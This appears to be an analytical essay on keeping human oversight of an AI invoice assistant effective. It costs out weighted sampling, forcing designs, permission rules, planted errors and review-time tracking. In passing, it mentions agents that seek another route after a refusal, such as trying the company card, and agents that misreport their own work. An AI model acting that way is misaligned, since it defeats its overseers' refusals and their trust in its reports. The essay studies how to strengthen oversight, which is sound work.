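Suppose the worker reads only 40 of the week's 200 invoices, mostly large ones. Assume also that 30 of the 200 are large and that a wrong one costs the firm $2,100. The other 170 are small, and a wrong one costs $100, so the average is still $400. The assistant gets 1% of each kind wrong. A check takes three minutes at $40 an hour and catches 80% of errors, however many invoices the worker reads. The worker corrects any error they catch at no extra cost and never queries a correct invoice.

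| What the worker reads | Hours a week | Cost of time | Loss from missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| All 200 | 10 | $400 | $160 | $560 |
| 40 at random | 2 | $80 | $672 | $752 |
| The 30 large ones and 10 small ones at random | 2 | $80 | $288 | $368 |

The weighted sample costs the firm $192 a week less than full checking, even though errors cost it $128 more. Sampling at random is hardly better than not checking at all, so nearly all of the benefit comes from knowing where the most money is at stake. Even if the worker's attention were poor and they caught only half of the errors in the weighted sample, the firm would be exactly as well off as with full checking that caught 80%. Two hours of checking a week is 24 minutes a day, which is short enough to avoid much of the decline that Mackworth measured.

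Reading the ten small invoices costs $20 and saves only $8. The other $12 pays for much the same protection against clusters of errors as the weekly spot checks considered earlier would give.

The main drawback is that the firm would send about 84 wrong payments a year, compared with 20 under full checking. Most would be small, but the firm's figures leave out what they cost the suppliers. Reading the small invoices is worth the time if each wrong one costs the firm and the supplier more than $250 combined. The worker also has to choose the large invoices by the amount on the purchase order, because if the assistant has entered a $60,000 invoice as $600, a list sorted by the assistant's figures will put it among the small ones.

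### Answering before the assistant does

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think at the moment of decision, for instance by hiding the assistant's answer until they have given their own. Doctors used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose before researchers applied the idea to AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice, but it misidentified the ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it.

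When the AI was wrong, forcing designs helped considerably, but people still did better without the AI. People who saw its suggestion right away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those using a forcing design and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing also cut the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%.

Across all the questions, though, forcing barely improved accuracy (57% right, against 56%). If people gained 19 points where the AI was wrong, they must have lost about five where it was right. That loss matters a great deal when the assistant is rarely wrong. Suppose those changes carried over to the invoice office, where 1% of entries are wrong, a miss costs $400 and a needless query costs $20. Forcing would then save 76 cents an invoice in errors and cost 99 cents in needless queries. Forcing would probably do better than that in practice, because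 the worker has a purchase order to compare against, but a forcing design needs testing at the error rate people will face.

Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Before judging the draft, participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both or neither. Those asked only about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than people who got no questions.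 A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, gives the opposite result, with the assumptions group having about half the no-question group's odds of judging a draft correctly. The paper describes the two results as consistent, so one of them may be mislabelled. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak support for either kind of question.

People also have to tolerate these designs. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the differences in how much they liked or trusted them were small and could be chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' participants thought the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that got them accepted more faulty drafts than any other group. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM's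 *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects consumers to abandon systems that demand effort, while professionals in medicine or law may accept them. Forcing may also help least the people who need it most, because people who enjoy effortful thinking tended to benefit more in Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 experiment.

A light version would suit the invoice office. The worker would type in the amount and account number from the supplier's document before seeing what the assistant entered. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to work. Participants who saw an AI model's suggestions adopted 61% of the wrong ones, but people who answered parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern of over-reliance. If the typing takes an extra minute per invoice and raises the catch rate from 80%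 to 90%, it would cost $27 a week and save $64 on the weighted sample, or cost $133 and save $80 on all 200 invoices.

### Asking for approval less often

Letting people set rules in advance should reduce the number of approval requests, and with it approval fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third group wrote four standing rules, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information, and set each to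 "allow", "ask" or "never".

The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time. People who wrote rules blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the requests arrived, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group.

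That counts against the idea that people read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. Perhaps participants felt that their rules had already done the screening. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone. The AI reviewer did better, cutting the requests to 10 while participants still blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. But it had referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, and a reviewer in real use would miss some. The few "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, and they didn't depend on anyone's attention. For the invoice firm, the equivalent is the software block on payments to accounts not on file.

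The content of approval requests matters as well as their frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had switched approvals off, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on one line, while file edits and plans get fuller displays. A worker can only guess how to answer "Approve batch 14?", but "Pay $60,000 to an account first used today" describes an action they can evaluate.

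One remedy is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. The assistant carries out harmless, reversible actions by itself, software blocks the worst, and a person decides the rest. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this approach and warns that it depends on correct sorting, since mistakes either block safe work or let dangerous actions through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which reports that software practitioners clicked through familiar requests, suggests showing in each request whether the action can be undone. It adds that assistants look for another route after a refusal. A worker who refuses a bank transfer may therefore need to rule out the payment altogether, or the assistant may try the company card.

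Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent finish a whole unit of work and then present the changes together. Related decisions are easier to judge side by side, and the worker can choose when to review them. This suits invoices, because no money goes out before the payment run. It wouldn't suit an agent that deletes files as it goes, because the worker would see the deletions only after they had happened.

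### Planting errors and timing reviews

Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. An invoice firm could do the same by putting a few deliberately wrong entries into each batch and using software to stop them before payment. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries, and suggest that someone who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

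Planting errors lets a firm measure how many errors a worker catches, which it otherwise couldn't do, but the measurement takes a long time. With two planted errors a week, a worker who catches 80% of them will miss at least two of the first eight about half the time, so a manager who reprimands people after a bad month will often reprimand good workers. After a year and 100 planted errors, the firm would know the catch rate to within about eight percentage points. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of.

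Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should make people more likely to report what they see. The ideal checker from the earlier calculation, with a sensitivity of 2.93, misses 18% of errors when 1% of invoices are wrong. If planted errors raise that share to 6% and the checker adjusts to it, they will miss only 6% of errors but query 8% of correct invoices instead of 2%. Across 200 invoices, that saves about $95 a week in real errors but costs about $240 in needless queries. Planting errors is therefore worthwhile only if it keeps people reading when they would otherwise have given up early or let their minds wander.

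The same method can test the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports that it can't. The firm could add an invoice citing a nonexistent purchase order and see whether the assistant reports a match.

Review time is an easier signal to collect. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that shrink while approvals stay constant, or that don't lengthen when the work gets more complicated. They also propose tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers can reuse the data to judge performance, and that workers can game it, since a measure tends to stop working once people know they must satisfy it. A worker who knows that the firm expects three minutes per invoice can leave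 each one open for three minutes without checking it.

Review time is still useful at the extremes. Forty approvals in forty seconds show that nobody read the invoices, but an average review time of two minutes instead of three shows very little. The firm could limit the harm by letting workers see their own figures and promising not to use those figures in appraisals, though workers would have to trust it to keep that promise.

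### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mackworth's half-hour breaks restored performance, and a short break after an hour of reading costs the invoice firm little. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks and sharing long jobs among several people, so that no one has to stay alert alone. They base these proposals on other research and don't test them on people supervising AI agents. Unlike a break, rotation requires each newcomer to recover the context, and someone who has never dealt with a supplier won't notice that its bank details look odd.

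They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without the assistant. Entering ten invoices by hand each week, at six minutes each, would take the worker an hour and cost $40. On the weighted sample, each percentage point on the catch rate is worth $6.40 a week, so the practice pays for itself if it keeps the rate about six points higher than it would otherwise be. Nobody knows whether it would, since the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thin and ten invoices a week may be too few to prevent one. But hand entry would also show the firm what its invoices currently look like and keep at least one person able to do the job when the assistant is down.

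These measures won't work if the firm rewards speed. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, and not to appoint reviewers who gain from approving. A worker whose bonus depends on clearing 200 invoices a week has a reason to skip the breaks.

### What the assistant can tell the worker

Workers can decide more easily where to look if an assistant reports which parts of its work it checked. A useful report might read "188 amounts match their purchase orders, 12 invoices have no order, and I compared no bank details." The last item is the most valuable because it points to a kind of error the worker may not have thought of. Agents sometimes misreport what they have done, so software should build the list of checks from the log of actions where it can. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest checking an agent's account of its work against the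 raw log.

The assistant can also mark the few cases that need judgment. Suppose it marks ten invoices as doubtful, and these include one of the week's two errors. If the average loss is again $400, reading a marked invoice saves $32 on average, while reading an unmarked one saves $1.68, less than the $2 it costs. The marks would be useless if the assistant marked all 200 invoices or none. People may also treat unmarked invoices as verified, even though half the errors are among them.

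Expressing doubt in words is less precise. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which phrasing uncertainty in the first person reduced people's reliance on an AI model's answers, and other work in which questions that prompted people to reason helped them spot flawed claims. Lower reliance is an improvement only if people become warier of wrong answers in particular. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which varied how much detail and explanation came with AI advice, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. The richer displays changed how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice.

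Uniform confidence does harm for a related reason. Kubsch argues that readers take fluent, assured prose as a sign of competence and keep preferring a confident source until an error exposes it. If an assistant sounds equally sure of all 200 entries, the worker loses the one signal they might have used to choose which to read.

### Where the remedy belongs

Kubsch thinks the lasting safeguard has to be in the person. He calls the protection from forcing designs a "walled garden" because it ends when the user leaves the system that supplies the prompts. He also thinks that having another AI do the checking doesn't solve the problem, since somebody must still decide whether to accept its report. In his view, people need a disposition to notice when a claim doesn't fit what they know, and to follow that up even when the claim sounds authoritative. They could acquire it through support that a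 teacher gradually withdraws.

Kubsch is writing mainly about science students, and his argument is strong for them because they will use many assistants that no teacher has chosen. The invoice worker's position is different because every payment passes through one system that the firm controls, and the worker never needs to work outside it. Kubsch also accepts that the disposition works only for people who already know enough to check a claim, that it is unevenly distributed, and that researchers have yet to test it as something they can measure.

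Evidence is mixed on whether making people warier of AI helps. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report from three experiments in a medical setting that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a similar intervention lowered people's general trust in AI without reducing the influence of its specific errors. A worker who is suspicious of the assistant in general still doesn't know which invoice is wrong. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) similarly argues that experts who assess mental health for the courts need structured external procedures, because being aware of their own biases isn't enough.

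Mitchell and colleagues argue that the duty belongs to developers and employers but now falls almost entirely on users. Their best argument is that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgment at the time, so they keep working as tiredness weakens that judgment and makes it harder to stay vigilant. System design helps too, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer they can hardly control, a problem users can't fix by paying more attention.

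In the invoice office, the firm can take the most effective measures. A manager sets how many invoices the worker reads, so the firm can cut the number from 200 to 40 but the worker can't. The firm can also install a block on unknown accounts, which the worker can't do, and ask its vendor for forcing steps that consumers might refuse. Legal duties on employers and developers would give them another reason to act. The worker's wariness still matters for mistakes that nobody planned for, such as an invoice from a familiar supplier that has every figure right but arrives a month early.
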